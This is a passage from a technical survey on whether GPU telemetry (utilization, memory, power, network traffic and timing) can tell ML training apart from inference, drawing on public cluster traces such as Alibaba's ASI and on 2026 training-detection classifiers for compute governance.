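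Utilization varied widely among the served models. The median for Qwen, Alibaba's family of language models, was 26%, which was 2.7 times the median for click-through prediction (about 10%) and 9.6 times the median for BERT (about 3%). A rule that classified anything above 20% as training would misclassify more than half of the Qwen services.

The paper also gives a median of 5% for generative AI serving as a whole, which is hard to reconcile with 26% for its most popular language models. Other generative models may have been much less busy than Qwen, or the two figures may average over different periods or units. The paper doesn't explain the difference, so the 5% figure doesn't establish the normal level for a language-model service.

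It is also unclear what the percentage measures. Li and colleagues call it SM utilization and attribute the low figure to memory, which is the bottleneck when a server generates an answer. That explanation works if the figure measures SM activity. But ASI's monitoring software queried the GPU driver, so the figure may be the standard time-based reading, which would be close to 100% for a server that was constantly generating answers. In that case, 5% means that the GPUs were mostly waiting for requests. The ambiguity matters because a classifier should treat a busy service very differently from a nearly unused one.

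Other jobs on the same server also affected training utilization. ASI fills spare processor cores with CPU-only jobs, and on about 80% of servers these jobs used more cores than the GPU jobs did. Median utilization for training was 10% lower on those servers than on the others, and the 90th percentile was 18% lower. If an operator set a utilization threshold using only the other servers, it would therefore miss some training on these.

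### Memory and network traffic

Generative AI services used 94% of their GPU memory, and services running classical neural networks used 20%. The median for all online inference was 30%. Offline inference used more GPU memory than online inference, which Li and colleagues attribute to most offline jobs running generative AI and most online jobs not doing so. Training used the most memory. High memory use is therefore better evidence of a large generative model than of training.

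Memory use is more informative when combined with utilization. A GPU with full memory and 5% utilization is probably serving a generative model, because a training job that fills the memory normally keeps the processors busy too. Exceptions include a stalled training run and a model that a developer has loaded but isn't using. The combination doesn't help distinguish training from offline inference, which can keep a GPU just as busy.

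Li and colleagues report network traffic by server, not by job. Since a server can host several types of job, they grouped servers by job mix and compared the six most common mixes. Servers that ran only training had the most traffic, because most training at ASI involves generative models spread over many GPUs. This agrees with the expectation that training GPUs exchange a lot of data, but server-level data can't be used to calculate how often a traffic rule would misclassify individual jobs.

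Serving is also starting to use the network more. In prefill-decode disaggregation, separate groups of GPUs handle the two phases of serving, and the prefill group must send its working memory of the prompt, the KV cache, to the decode group before the answer can begin. The average number of GPUs ASI used this way each day grew from 1,041 to 3,841 during the six-month trace. Users of these services also ask for GPUs that are close together on the network, as users with large training jobs do. A rule that classifies jobs by heavy traffic between servers would probably have made more mistakes at the end of the trace than at the beginning, although the paper does not give separate traffic figures for these services.

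### Running time

The median ASI job ran for five hours. Training and online inference tasks ran for similar lengths of time, and offline inference tasks were shorter. Development sessions ran longest because people left them open. Running time can therefore help identify offline inference, but it hardly separates training from online inference.

The median duration in the public execution records is much shorter, at 0.42 hours (about 25 minutes). These records count pods, not whole jobs, and include many pods that never became ready. The two independent studies also describe this table differently. Zhang and Liao treat its duration column as a time that users declared in advance, while Meiyi Li reports that the table holds submission, start and end times. If the column is the end time minus the start time, its value was unknown until the job ended. An operator classifying jobs at submission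 could not use it, and Zhang and Liao's predictor, which relied heavily on duration, would perform better in tests than in use.

### Daily and weekly rhythm

Users requested more GPUs during the day than late at night for both training and online inference, so the number of requests does not distinguish the two, but utilization does. Online inference utilization rose and fell each day with the number of people using the services, while training utilization stayed level around the clock. Offline inference followed a weekly pattern, dropping sharply at the weekend.

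Hourly data is fine enough to show a daily rhythm, which makes this one of the few time patterns that survive in the public files. An analyst could compare a pod's average utilization by day and by night over several days:

daily swing = (average by day − average by night) / overall average

A service that averages 30% by day and 10% by night, with an overall average of 20%, has a daily swing of 1. A training job that runs steadily has a swing near 0. A service with customers in many time zones could too, so a low swing is weaker evidence of training than a high swing is of a service.

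The method needs several days of readings, and most jobs don't last that long. Even among high-priority tasks, only one in ten ran for more than 24 hours. An analyst could join successive pods of the same service into a longer series, but only with the job identifiers, which are mostly blank in the execution records. The published curves also add up thousands of jobs of each type, so they don't show how many individual services had a clear repeating pattern.

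ASI's scheduling hides some of this rhythm in machine-level data. Users can put a high-priority service on "standby" when they expect little traffic. ASI then replaces the service's main program with a command that does nothing, keeps its container ready and lets low-priority jobs use the GPUs. Standby capacity reached as much as 10,000 GPU-hours around midnight, and low-priority jobs used about 90% of it on average. The server therefore appears busy all night, but the pod records list the two jobs separately.

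### Priority and the resources requested

Offline inference was almost entirely low priority, and the other main types were almost entirely high priority. Suppose an analyst labels every low-priority job as offline inference. On the GPU-hour reading of the shares:

- recall = 98.6%
- precision = 21.3 / 22.7 = 94%, or 90% if all the "other" jobs were low priority

The rule needs one column of the scheduler record and no telemetry. It works because low-priority jobs are cheaper but ASI can stop them at any time, which suits work that nobody is waiting for. But priority reflects what the user was willing to pay for, so the rule would group training run at low priority to save money, as about 6% of ASI's training was, with the offline jobs. Priority also doesn't separate training from live serving, since 94.1% of training and 99.6% of online inference were high priority.

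The number of CPU cores that users requested per GPU also differed by type:

| Job type | Median CPU cores per GPU |
|---|---|
| Development | 16 |
| Training | 11 |
| Online inference | 8 |
| Offline inference | 4 |

The ranges around these medians were wide, and the hardware accounts for part of the difference. A server with eight NVIDIA H20 GPUs may have 192 cores, or 24 per GPU, while a server with a single A10 may have 128. ASI limits the ratio of cores to GPUs by server type. Requests also varied by model. Services for click-through prediction requested a median of 24 cores, BERT services 8 and Qwen services 4. A classifier trained on this ratio to recognize training jobs could instead learn to recognize recommendation models.

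More than 99% of jobs specified a GPU model, which is another clue to the kind of machine-learning model they ran. Generative AI accounted for 92% of the use of the H800, a high-end NVIDIA chip, but only 16% of the use of the older A10. However, training and inference both ran on the most powerful GPUs, so the GPU model alone doesn't distinguish them there.

### Missing execution records

Meiyi Li tried to match the periods of execution in the pod-hour table with the scheduling delays in the execution summary, but only 47.1% of the periods matched, covering 58.8% of GPU-hours. The match rate jumps around day 108 of the 185-day trace, and from day 110 onward all but about 109 GPU-hours out of 251.9 million match. The "standby" status first appears on day 109, and so does the field that identifies a server's rack, according to Zhang and Liao. Around that time, Alibaba probably changed how it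 recorded jobs.

An analyst who trained a classifier on the early months and tested it on the later ones would therefore mistake a change in record-keeping for a change in the jobs. Using only days 110 to 184, as Meiyi Li did to analyze delays, avoids the problem but discards more than half the trace.

The same gap probably affected Zhang and Liao's results. They counted 255 million GPU-hours of demand in the execution summary against a supply of 588 million, and took the difference as a sign that the cluster had enough capacity. But Li and colleagues report that jobs reserved 93% of GPU capacity. The execution summary seems to lack many of the jobs that filled the cluster in the early months, so any total of GPU use based on that table alone would be too low.

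Zhang and Liao found that 52.7% of the execution records with a readiness status never became ready. They concluded that the GPUs were held without doing useful work, but did not check this against the utilization readings. If they are right, more than half of these records have a job type but no computation. However, the cluster software marks a pod as ready only if it passes any check that its owner has set, so a program could compute for hours without counting as ready. A classifier's test set should therefore be limited to pods that show some GPU activity, whatever their readiness status.

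### No power readings

The trace has no power measurements, so Meiyi Li estimated them. For pods of declared type k with w GPU-hours on a chip with rated power T, the energy is

E = T · w · [φ + (1 − φ) · gₖ(u)]

Here φ is the share of rated power that an idle GPU draws, which the central estimate sets at 20%. Utilization is u, and gₖ is the curve that converts utilization into extra power for job type k. At full utilization, a training GPU is estimated to draw 100% of its rated power and an online inference GPU 64%.

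These estimates are reasonable for studying electricity demand, but they can't be used to test a classifier because the job type was used to calculate them. Training would be easy to identify by its estimated power even if real GPUs showed no such difference. The published measurements that Meiyi Li collected to check the curves suggest that job types are harder to tell apart in practice. Training averaged roughly 69% to 87% of rated power in the closest studies, while online inference ranged from 36% to 93% and offline inference from 64% to 91%.

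### Chips and training runs that limit the comparison

At least 59.4% of ASI's GPUs did not come from NVIDIA. Li and colleagues anonymize these chips as XPU-A to XPU-E and publish inventory shares for four of them (29.0%, 20.0%, 5.8% and 4.6%), with the fifth grouped under "others". Streaming multiprocessor (SM) is NVIDIA's name for its own hardware, and the paper doesn't explain which metric replaces SM utilization on the other chips. If each maker measures activity differently, the same percentage could mean different things on different servers. The pod records include the GPU model, so an analyst can separate the data by chip.

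The software for these chips also changed during the trace. XPU-A has higher theoretical specifications than the H20 but at first reached only 80% of the H20's performance on generative AI, because standard programs were poorly suited to it. Alibaba rewrote parts of the software, which cut the response time of language-model services on XPU-A by up to 43%, and demand for the chip rose sharply from around day 120. A classifier trained on XPU-A services from the early months might not recognize the same services later.

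The trace also excludes the pre-training of Alibaba's largest foundation models, which runs on separate clusters with the most advanced hardware. The remaining training jobs were mostly fine-tuning, recommendation models and generative models below the largest scale. Some were still large, and the largest generative AI job used over 2,000 GPUs at once. A classifier that separated training from serving perfectly on ASI would therefore still be untested on the kind of run that a compute threshold is meant to catch.

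## Classifiers built in 2026 to detect training

Testing whether a classifier can tell training from inference requires jobs of both kinds, reliable labels, and readings frequent enough to show what the chip is doing. None of the traces described so far has all three. The ASI trace has declared job types but only hourly averages and no power readings. The MIT Supercloud trace has far more frequent readings, but its labelled jobs are all training runs.

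Other detailed production data exists, but outsiders can rarely use it. *Characterizing Production GPU Workloads using System-wide Telemetry Data* (2025) relies on readings from Perlmutter, a US government supercomputer, which only authorized users can obtain. The size of such data is another obstacle. *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters* (Lei, Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) uses readings taken every second from 756 GPUs at a university for 31 days, totaling 162 GB. At that rate, ASI's 155,410 GPUs would produce roughly 200 terabytes in six months. The university data also had no reliable job types. The team sorted jobs into training, batch inference and serving by keywords in the job metadata, and intended the labels only for coarse grouping.

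In 2026, two teams that wanted to detect training therefore ran and labelled their own programs, as the MIT team had, but included inference. This also let them choose the sensors and repeat runs. However, their data contains only the jobs they thought to run.

### 1,404 runs and nine readings

Robi Rahman of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, and Sabiha Tajdari of the University of Virginia made the more varied collection for *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*. They report 162 distinct workloads, but their table adds up to 149.

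| Kind of run | Runs | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 446 | image and language models, some with up to 70 billion weights |
| Disguised training | 421 | training set up to look like something else |
| Inference | 352 | 264 runs of language models, the rest mostly images and speech |
| Other | 185 | scientific computing, cryptocurrency mining, video processing, idle GPUs |

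The runs took about 65 hours in all, so the average run lasted under three minutes. Once a second, the monitor read nine values from the NVIDIA Management Library (NVML), the standard interface for checking on the company's GPUs:

- GPU utilization and memory utilization
- memory in use
- power draw
- temperature
- the clock speeds of the processors and the memory
- traffic to and from the rest of the computer (two readings)

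Polling these counters did not measurably slow the programs. By contrast, Rahman and Tajdari cite an overhead of 1,200% to 5,300% for a method based on NVIDIA's detailed profiling tool. At that overhead, a one-hour job would take 13 to 54 hours.

### From readings to a verdict

The classifier works on short pieces of a run:

1. It cuts the readings into 30-second windows, with a new window starting every 15 seconds. This gave 26,496 windows.
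2. It turns each window into 166 numbers, called features.
3. A random forest of 400 decision trees votes on whether the window is training.

Most of the features, 117 of them, are plain statistics such as the mean, spread and maximum of each reading. Fifteen measure rhythm by comparing a reading with itself a few seconds later. For a reading x with mean x̄, the autocorrelation at a delay of k seconds is

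r(k) = Σₜ (xₜ − x̄)(xₜ₊ₖ − x̄) / Σₜ (xₜ − x̄)²

Rahman and Tajdari computed the autocorrelation r(k), which is the correlation between a signal and the same signal k seconds later, for utilization, power and memory at delays of 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 seconds. If power rises and falls in a ten-second cycle, r(10) is high and r(5) is strongly negative. Other features measure how quickly memory fills after the start, how much of the window the GPU spends idle, and how often it switches between busy and idle.

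Arithmetic intensity is the number of calculations per byte of memory traffic. In tests on an H100, it fell within the range for training in 101 of 286 configurations (35%) that were not training. Language-model prefill matched training almost exactly, so arithmetic intensity alone cannot separate the two, which is a good reason to include timing.

For practical use, they propose two forests in sequence. The first uses every feature to identify machine-learning jobs. The second separates training from inference and does not use absolute levels of power, memory and clock speed, so that it cannot simply learn how much power a particular chip draws.

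### How good the scores are

Across the whole collection, including the disguised runs, the random forest reached 98.2% accuracy, with 97.4% precision, 98.9% recall and a false-positive rate of 3.06%. Always answering "training" would have been right for 62% of runs. Logistic regression, which adds up weighted features, reached 89.8% accuracy, so combinations of features matter. Shortening the windows to five seconds made almost no difference.

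The four scores are slightly inconsistent. The share of test windows that were training works out to about 54% from the precision and about 65% from the accuracy. Averaging over several rounds of testing may explain the difference. Both shares are high, and precision would be lower on a cluster where training was rarer.

Rahman and Tajdari put all the windows from each run in either the training data or the test data. This avoids the weakness in the Supercloud challenge, where readings from one job could be in both. But each workload ran about nine times on average, so the classifier could still have trained on another run of the program it was tested on. In a stricter test, they left out one ordinary workload at a time and trained a classifier on the others, which averaged 97.6% on the missing workload. This is probably the best single figure for how the method handles an unfamiliar, undisguised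 program, although the missing program still came from the same laboratory and the collection often included closely related programs.

The explanation for the results on several GPUs is less convincing. Rahman and Tajdari write that the classifier learned to recognize NVLink traffic, but none of the nine readings measures that traffic. The classifier may have picked up an indirect effect, such as GPUs pausing together while they wait for data.

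### A GPU model it had never seen

The nine GPU models ranged from a laptop card to the B200, a recent datacenter chip. To test the classifier on new hardware, Rahman and Tajdari trained it on eight models and tested it on the ninth, repeating this for each model. It scored 100% on every held-out model except the B200, where it scored 99.8% according to their table and 99.4% according to their text.

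Variety in the training data seems to matter a lot. Classifiers trained on data from only one GPU model stayed above 90% accuracy when the training and test chips were both datacenter chips. A classifier trained on a consumer card often scored below 50% on a datacenter chip, which is worse than chance.

The test is still easier than it sounds, because the other eight models had run many of the same programs and most of the work was therefore not new to the classifier. Some of the "new" chips also had a very similar chip in the training data, since the collection has two versions of the A100 and two of the H100. The B200's only relatives from its own generation were consumer cards, and it is the only model on which the classifier made mistakes. These results are encouraging for an operator who adds a new NVIDIA chip to a known set of jobs, but they don't show how well the classifier works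 when the chip and the jobs are both new.

### Power recordings from one chip

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Simone Gargiulo of Pivotal Research and Gabriel Kulp of Intelligence Security Laboratories used a single signal, the current drawn by one NVIDIA H200. They clamped a probe around its power cables and recorded about ten million readings a second for five seconds at a time. An inspector with such a probe does not have to trust readings that pass through the operator's software.

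Of the 930 recordings, 680 are of 17 language models with 4 to 21 billion weights. Each model ran inference and three kinds of training, ten times each. The other 250 recordings are of programs unrelated to AI or of an idle GPU. For the main test, Gargiulo and Kulp trained the classifier on some of the models and tested it on the rest. It sorted the recordings into training, inference and non-AI with 97% accuracy, compared with 55% for always answering "training". The macro-averaged F1 score, which combines precision and recall and gives each class equal weight, was 0.955.

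Each model used the same batch size for inference and ordinary training, so the recordings differ only in the task. The classifier's 30 features describe how the signal is spread across low and high frequencies and leave out how much current the chip draws. The stages of a training step differed most clearly below 200 cycles per second. Measuring frequencies up to that limit takes at least 400 readings a second, and the Supercloud data, the most detailed trace in this comparison, has ten a second.

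Classifiers using the slower readings in Rahman and Tajdari's collection therefore probably detect training in a different way. For three of Gargiulo and Kulp's models, a full training cycle took between 1.06 and 1.24 seconds. With one reading a second, a 1.24-second cycle would appear as a wave about five seconds long, if it appeared at all. A classifier could still use that false wave, but it would change with the model and the batch size.

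Two choices made detecting training easier than it would be in real monitoring. Gargiulo and Kulp adjusted the training settings so that every five-second recording contained at least one complete weight update, the stage that stood out most. A larger model with longer steps could train for five seconds without completing one. The inference runs also only repeated forward passes and never generated an answer, so they left out decode, which is part of serving real users. Decode is limited by memory speed, and Gargiulo and Kulp expect the weight update to be as well. The two stages might therefore look alike in the power signal, but the recordings contain no decode to compare.

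Both detectors performed worse when the operator tried to disguise training.

### When a language model resembles a physics simulation

*Minos*, by Jain, Jiang and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, was built to predict how a program would respond to a limit on the GPU's clock speed, so that operators could control power use. It was not built to detect training, but it is relevant here because the team grouped AI and scientific programs by power alone, without regard to their purpose.

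They measured power every one or two milliseconds on AMD's MI300X chip. They kept the samples that reached at least half of the chip's rated power, divided each by the rated power, and counted how many fell between 0.5 and 0.6, between 0.6 and 0.7, and so on up to 2.0. The shares form a list v for each program. The distance between two programs is

d(v, w) = 1 − (v · w) / (|v| |w|)

which is 0 when the two lists have the same proportions.

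Grouping programs by this distance gave three clusters, which the team called low-spike, high-spike and mixed. The high-spike group contained inference with LLaMA language models and the image generator Stable Diffusion, alongside LAMMPS, LULESH and LSMS, which simulate molecules, shock waves and materials. Most of these programs keep the chip's arithmetic units busy. When the team later added inference with the language model Qwen1.5-MoE, its nearest neighbour was MILC, a particle-physics simulation, at a distance of only 0.01.

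A program could also change groups. LLaMA 3 inference was in the low-spike group with small batches, but with larger ones it moved to the mixed group according to the paper's text, or the high-spike group according to its table. MILC moved from low-spike to mixed when its problem size grew. A label learned from one run may therefore be wrong for the next run of the same code.

The list v discards the order of the samples, which weakens this evidence against detection. Suppose one program alternates between 60% and 120% of rated power every millisecond, and another spends its first half at 60% and its second half at 120%. Their lists are identical, so the distance between them is 0, but any method that uses timing would separate them. *Minos* shows that the amount of power a program draws is a poor guide to its purpose, and Gargiulo and Kulp's result suggests that the way its power changes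 over time is a better one.

### Laboratory runs and production jobs

| | Rahman and Tajdari | Gargiulo and Kulp | ASI trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | researchers ran the jobs | researchers ran the jobs | users declared them |
| Readings | one a second | about 10 million a second | one average an hour |
| Length | under 3 minutes on average | 5 seconds | median job of 5 hours |
| Hardware | nine NVIDIA models, up to 8 GPUs | one NVIDIA H200 | at least 59% of GPUs not from NVIDIA |
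| Training | 62% of runs | 55% of recordings | about a fifth, probably of GPU time |

A three-minute run yields 11 windows of the kind Rahman and Tajdari used, one of which covers the start, when memory fills up. A two-day job yields more than 11,000, nearly all from the middle. *Grid-Oriented Probabilistic Load Forecasting for AI Data Centers* (2026) reports that jobs longer than a day account for 70% of GPU-hours on the Supercloud cluster. A classifier that relies on the first half-minute would have little useful data in a spot check of such a job, because the check would probably miss the start.

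Production jobs also pause. Lei and colleagues counted as a pause any period of at least five seconds in which a program was loaded but the GPU was almost idle. In jobs that ran for two hours or more, pauses took up 13% of training time and 61% of live-serving time. One pause in ten lasted 44 seconds or longer, enough to fill a 30-second window. Rahman and Tajdari put idle GPUs in the "other" class, so their classifier might give that label to a pause in a training job. If it did so for the whole 13%, recall by window would fall from 98.9% to about 86%. Classifying each job by a vote of all its windows would correct most of these errors, provided that the busy windows resembled the classifier's training data.

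Pauses could help identify serving, but the laboratory runs are poorly suited to teaching a classifier this. Gargiulo and Kulp's programs ran in a continuous loop, and Rahman and Tajdari list serving many users at once as a gap in their collection. Idle time also varies between services. When Lei and colleagues replayed public records of requests to commercial AI services, the GPU was idle for 14% to 76% of the time.

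In the laboratory, each GPU ran one job at a time, but a production GPU may run several. According to Tom's Hardware's *Alibaba Cloud says it cut Nvidia AI GPU use by 82%*, the company let single GPUs serve several language models in a months-long test, which reduced the number of chips needed from 1,192 to 213. Like GPU sharing on Alibaba's PAI cluster, this is unlikely to affect large training jobs. The main risk is that a classifier mistakes a shared, constantly busy serving chip for one that is training a model.

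Rahman and Tajdari tested only NVIDIA chips released since 2020, and only in single servers, whereas the largest training runs use many servers. Jain and colleagues found that AMD's and NVIDIA's tools measure utilization differently and declined to compare the two directly. A classifier trained on NVIDIA readings would need retraining, or at least new tests, before being used on the non-NVIDIA chips in a cluster like ASI.

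### What a test on a released trace would need

A useful trace would have readings for each GPU at least once a second and the scheduler's record of which job held each GPU and when. It would also need the chip model, and consistent codes for jobs and users so that an analyst could avoid putting related jobs in both the training and test data. It should keep the pauses, and it should cover all the jobs on the cluster or a random sample of them so that its share of training matches the cluster's.

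Labeling is the hardest part, because someone with access to the code would have to check what each sampled job did. Measuring a false-positive rate of about 3% to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, would require around 1,100 non-training jobs, and more if many were repeats of the same program. Rahman and Tajdari's collection has 537 non-training runs from only about 56 workloads.

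The Supercloud data already allows part of this test because it includes five of Rahman and Tajdari's nine readings (both utilization figures, memory in use, temperature and power). An analyst could retrain the classifier on those five, average the Supercloud readings over each second, and count how many of the labelled training runs the classifier detects, which would measure only recall. The Supercloud chips are V100s, older than any in the 2026 collection, so the unfamiliar hardware would also make this a harder test.

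A cluster like the one Lei and colleagues monitored is the best candidate for measuring false alarms. They recorded power, clock speeds and traffic every second on six GPU models, and they count 1,725 of their 11,791 long jobs as confirmed serving. An operator with data like this could run a published classifier on the confirmed serving jobs and release only the error rates, without publishing any customer's telemetry.

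## Which signals hold up from one trace to the next

No single public trace is good enough to test a training detector, but comparing several can show whether a signal means the same thing on different clusters. In this table, the interval is the time between hardware readings.

| Trace | Year of data | GPUs | Jobs | Interval | Job-type label | Model label | Live serving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
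| Philly | 2017 | 2,490 | 96,260 | 1 minute | none | none | no |
| Helios | 2020 | 6,416 | 3.36 million | not given | none | none | some inference, unlabeled |
| PAI | 2020 | 6,742 | 1.26 million | one average per instance | none | tag on about 9% of instances | yes, unlabeled |
| MIT Supercloud | 2021 | 448 | over 1 million, 3,430 labeled | 0.1 seconds | labeled runs are all training | 26 classes | none labeled |
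| Acme | 2023 | 4,704 | 1.09 million | 15 seconds, not linked to jobs | inferred by staff | none | no |
| Alibaba training trace | 2023 | over 800 servers | not given | no readings | all training | yes | no |
| ASI | 2025 | 155,410 | 14 million | 20 seconds, released as hourly averages | declared by users | declared by users | yes |

The GPU count for Philly comes from *Hybrid Learning and Optimization-Based Dynamic Scheduling for DL Workloads* (Dongare, Khan and colleagues, 2025). The paper lists only 2,096 GPUs for Helios, which seems to cover part of the release.

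Alibaba published the 2023 training trace for research on how jobs compete for the network. It covers two weeks in August and lists the model each job trained, such as ResNet or Llama. Its "type" column records the software framework, such as PyTorch, not the job's purpose.

ASI is the only trace that both includes live serving jobs and labels them. A training-only trace such as Philly can disprove a rule if it contains training jobs that the rule would miss, but it can't confirm one.

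### How the population of jobs changed

Li and colleagues compared ASI with two of the older traces. The median job ran for 23 minutes at PAI, 2 minutes at Acme and 5 hours at ASI. Between PAI and ASI, the average request grew from 2.6 GPUs to 11, and the share of jobs that specified a GPU model rose from 6% to over 99%. About 81% of PAI's tasks requested only part of a GPU. At ASI about 15% did, and they accounted for only 2% of the GPUs requested. Almost all GPU sharing at ASI involves small vision and recommendation models, because generative models usually fill a GPU's memory.

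Age explains only part of this, and a cluster's purpose seems to matter at least as much. Acme is newer than PAI but has shorter jobs, because most of them are brief evaluations. Philly is older than PAI, yet Dongare and colleagues put its average job at nearly eight hours, compared with about 74 minutes at PAI.

Suppose Alibaba had labeled PAI's jobs in 2020, trained a decision tree on them, and then used the same tree on ASI. A split at 23 minutes, which divides PAI's jobs in half, would put most of ASI's jobs on the "long" side. A split on whether the user specified a GPU model would send nearly every ASI job down a branch trained on 6% of PAI's jobs. The tree's utilization thresholds would also be based partly on shared chips, which are rare at ASI. The tree would still classify every job, so an operator could easily miss that the thresholds were out of date.

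A change in the base rate causes a separate problem, even if training looks the same on both clusters. Let b₁ be the share of training in the data used to build the classifier and b₂ the share on the new cluster. If the classifier's scores are accurate probabilities, the corrected odds are

new odds = old odds × [b₂ / (1 − b₂)] / [b₁ / (1 − b₁)]

If b₁ is 60%, roughly the share in Rahman and Tajdari's collection, and b₂ is 20%, roughly ASI's share of GPU time, the multiplier is 0.25/1.5, or one-sixth. A score of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, which the multiplier reduces to 0.67 to 1, so the corrected probability of training is 40%. The correction requires a good estimate of b₂ and doesn't help when the jobs themselves have changed.

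### Utilization and GPUs that are idle during a job

In the ASI trace, utilization helps tell training from live serving, since training had the highest utilization of the four job types and online inference had a median of 6%. But the other traces rule out a fixed threshold, because Philly's training jobs averaged 52% while the median PAI instance, in a mix of training and inference, was at about 4%.

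Utilization doesn't rise reliably with job size either. On the Japanese cluster described with Acme, the largest jobs had the highest median utilization, 98%. On Perlmutter, the American supercomputer, *Characterizing Production GPU Workloads using System-wide Telemetry Data* reports the highest averages, about 47% to 48%, for jobs with 33 to 512 GPUs. Above 512 GPUs, the median fell to around 20%, possibly because the GPUs spent more time waiting for one another.

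Even SM activity, the stricter measure, counts time when threads are stalled waiting for memory, so a server constantly generating answers should score high on either measure. Generative AI services at ASI were at only 5%, probably because many of their GPUs were waiting for requests.

Lei and colleagues studied this kind of waiting on their university cluster in 2026. They divided the GPU time of jobs that lasted at least two hours into three states:

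| State | What it means | Share of GPU time | Share of energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep idle | the job holds the GPU, but no program is loaded on it | 24% | 7% |
| Execution-idle | a program is loaded but does almost nothing for at least 5 seconds | 15% | 10% |
| Active | the program is working | 61% | 83% |

"Almost nothing" means that compute and memory activity are below 5% and that traffic between GPUs and with the rest of the server is below 1 GB per second. GPU utilization is near zero in both idle states, but one L40S drew about 110 watts while execution-idle and about 35 watts in deep idle. Power stayed high throughout a pause extended to 2,048 seconds. An operator with power readings can therefore tell a job that has loaded its program from one that is still downloading files.

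Frequent pauses suggest live serving, but they don't separate training from batch inference, which spent 13% and 12% of their running time execution-idle. Pauses are also unreliable for classifying single jobs. About 25.2% of long jobs spent more than a fifth of their time execution-idle, but only 14.6% of long jobs were confirmed serving. A rule that labeled every long job above that threshold as serving would have a precision of at most 58%, even if it caught all the confirmed serving jobs.

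Some services hardly pause. In the team's replays of public request logs, the GPU was idle from 14% of the time (Qwen's chat requests) to 76% (Azure's coding requests). The replays counted pauses shorter than five seconds, which the cluster's definition of idleness excludes. By that definition the Qwen service would have been idle even less, so it would be hard to distinguish from training by its pauses.

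### Power draw in training and inference

No trace in the table can show whether power separates training from serving. Supercloud links power readings to individual jobs but has no jobs labeled as serving. Its power readings still contain information that the scheduler's records lack. According to *Grid-Oriented Probabilistic Load Forecasting for AI Data Centers*, changes in the number of GPUs in use explain only 31% of the variance in the cluster's five-minute power changes, and the rest comes from changes within running jobs.

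Laboratory measurements cover both kinds of work. Vercellino, Willard and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles for Whole-Facility Data Center Infrastructure*, recorded power ten times a second on servers with four H100 GPUs. Each server's processors and GPUs are together rated for a maximum power of 3.52 kW.

| Workload | Servers | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Training an image generator (Stable Diffusion) | 16 | 12 to 48 kW, or 0.75 to 3 kW per server |
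| Offline inference, Llama 3 with 70 billion weights | 1 | leveled off at about 2.8 kW |
| Online inference, same model | 1 | leveled off at about 2.9 kW |

None of the training jobs, including the fine-tuning of a 70-billion-weight Llama 2 model, stayed close to the rated maximum power. In simulations of whole data centers based on these profiles, power peaked at 73% of the rated maximum for training and fine-tuning and at 80% for inference.

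Inference thus had a higher peak power draw than training, whereas in the cloud study described earlier, training came closer to the hardware's maximum because many GPUs peaked at the same time. The difference may come from the set-up of Vercellino and colleagues' fine-tuning runs, in which each GPU processed one example at a time and the software moved the weights, gradients and optimizer state to main memory, so computing alternated with data transfers. Neither result supports a rule that high average power means training.

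Variation in power is a better clue, but it isn't decisive. During fine-tuning, power rose and fell with the training steps, and the swings grew with the number of servers, but a busy online service also had sudden drops in power.

Training jobs can also contain stretches of inference. The image model's largest power swings came when the job paused training to generate test pictures. A classifier that labeled such a stretch as inference would describe it correctly but misclassify the job as a whole.

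### Memory and network traffic

Memory use supports the distinction only weakly, because generative AI services at ASI filled nearly all of their GPU memory too.

Low GPU memory use doesn't rule out training. Vercellino and colleagues' fine-tuning runs kept the model's training state in main memory, which greatly reduces the memory needed on each GPU. A classifier that used GPU memory would therefore need main-memory readings too. Many users also reserve more GPU memory than they need. On Perlmutter, 55% of jobs that requested 80 GB GPUs never used more than half of that memory.

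Network traffic is a better signal at ASI and Acme. ASI's training-only servers had the most traffic, but heavy traffic is becoming a weaker sign of training as more services run prefill and decode on separate groups of GPUs. These services used up to 12,000 GPUs a day at ASI. Acme's servers sent about as much data as they received, but most of PAI's training and inference tasks received far more than they sent.

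The readings also vary between clusters. Some GPU models at Lei and colleagues' university, including the L40S, have no NVLink, so programs on them exchange gradients over other connections. A classifier that relied on NVLink traffic would not work on those GPUs. A server's network-card traffic can come from reading files as well as from training, so a classifier that relied on it could mistake a job loading a large dataset for distributed training.

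### GPU count, running time and daily rhythm

GPU count was a very good signal at Acme, where a few large jobs used nearly all the GPU time, but Acme had no live services. ASI did, and its median generative AI job, including both training and inference, requested four GPUs. Services there mostly run small models. Among the Qwen models, those with fewer than 30 billion weights used 60.9% of GPU-hours, and those with more than 100 billion used 4.1%. Since a service can run many copies of a small model, it can use as many GPUs in total as a training run. GPUs per copy would probably separate services from training runs better, if the records include that number.

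The recorded count can also exceed the number of GPUs a job uses. Perlmutter's scheduler assigns whole servers, so a user who requests one GPU gets four, and 85% of jobs there have exactly four.

At Philly, running time supports the distinction only in that the training jobs were long. At ASI, training and online inference tasks ran for similar lengths of time. Cluster rules also limit running times, and Perlmutter ends any job that reaches 48 hours. *OpenTela* (Yao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that serves language models from research clusters where a job may keep its machines for no more than 12 hours. New jobs replace the expired ones while users keep the same web address. In the scheduler's log, such a service could look like a training run that restarts every 12 hours.

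Running time is more useful for ruling jobs out. On the university cluster, jobs of two hours or more used 91% of the GPU energy attributed to jobs, so an operator who ignored shorter jobs would miss little of the computing unless someone had split a long run into short pieces.

The daily rhythm of utilization has good support as a signal at ASI, where utilization followed users' waking hours for online inference and stayed level for training. No other trace in the table has labeled serving jobs that could confirm this. The number of GPUs requested doesn't distinguish the two at ASI, because it rose by day for both. In a simulation using the request pattern of Microsoft's Azure service, Vercellino and colleagues found a clear daily cycle at moderate load, but it faded at 80% average utilization because the servers were already saturated. A service with too few GPUs for its customers could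 therefore look as steady as training.

ASI's public files also number the days from the start of the trace, so, as Li notes, the data can't be matched to a calendar. An analyst could probably find the weekends from the weekly drop in offline inference, but would have trouble identifying holidays, when a service's traffic may change.

### Job names

Researchers have classified jobs by name at Acme and in Lei and colleagues' study, which suggests that names help when users choose them honestly. But outsiders can't use any trace in the table to measure how often a name correctly separates training from serving. The Philly and Acme releases leave out job names, the Supercloud team deleted them, and PAI's are scrambled. Alibaba's 2023 training trace lists them but has no serving jobs for comparison.

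### Request logs without hardware readings

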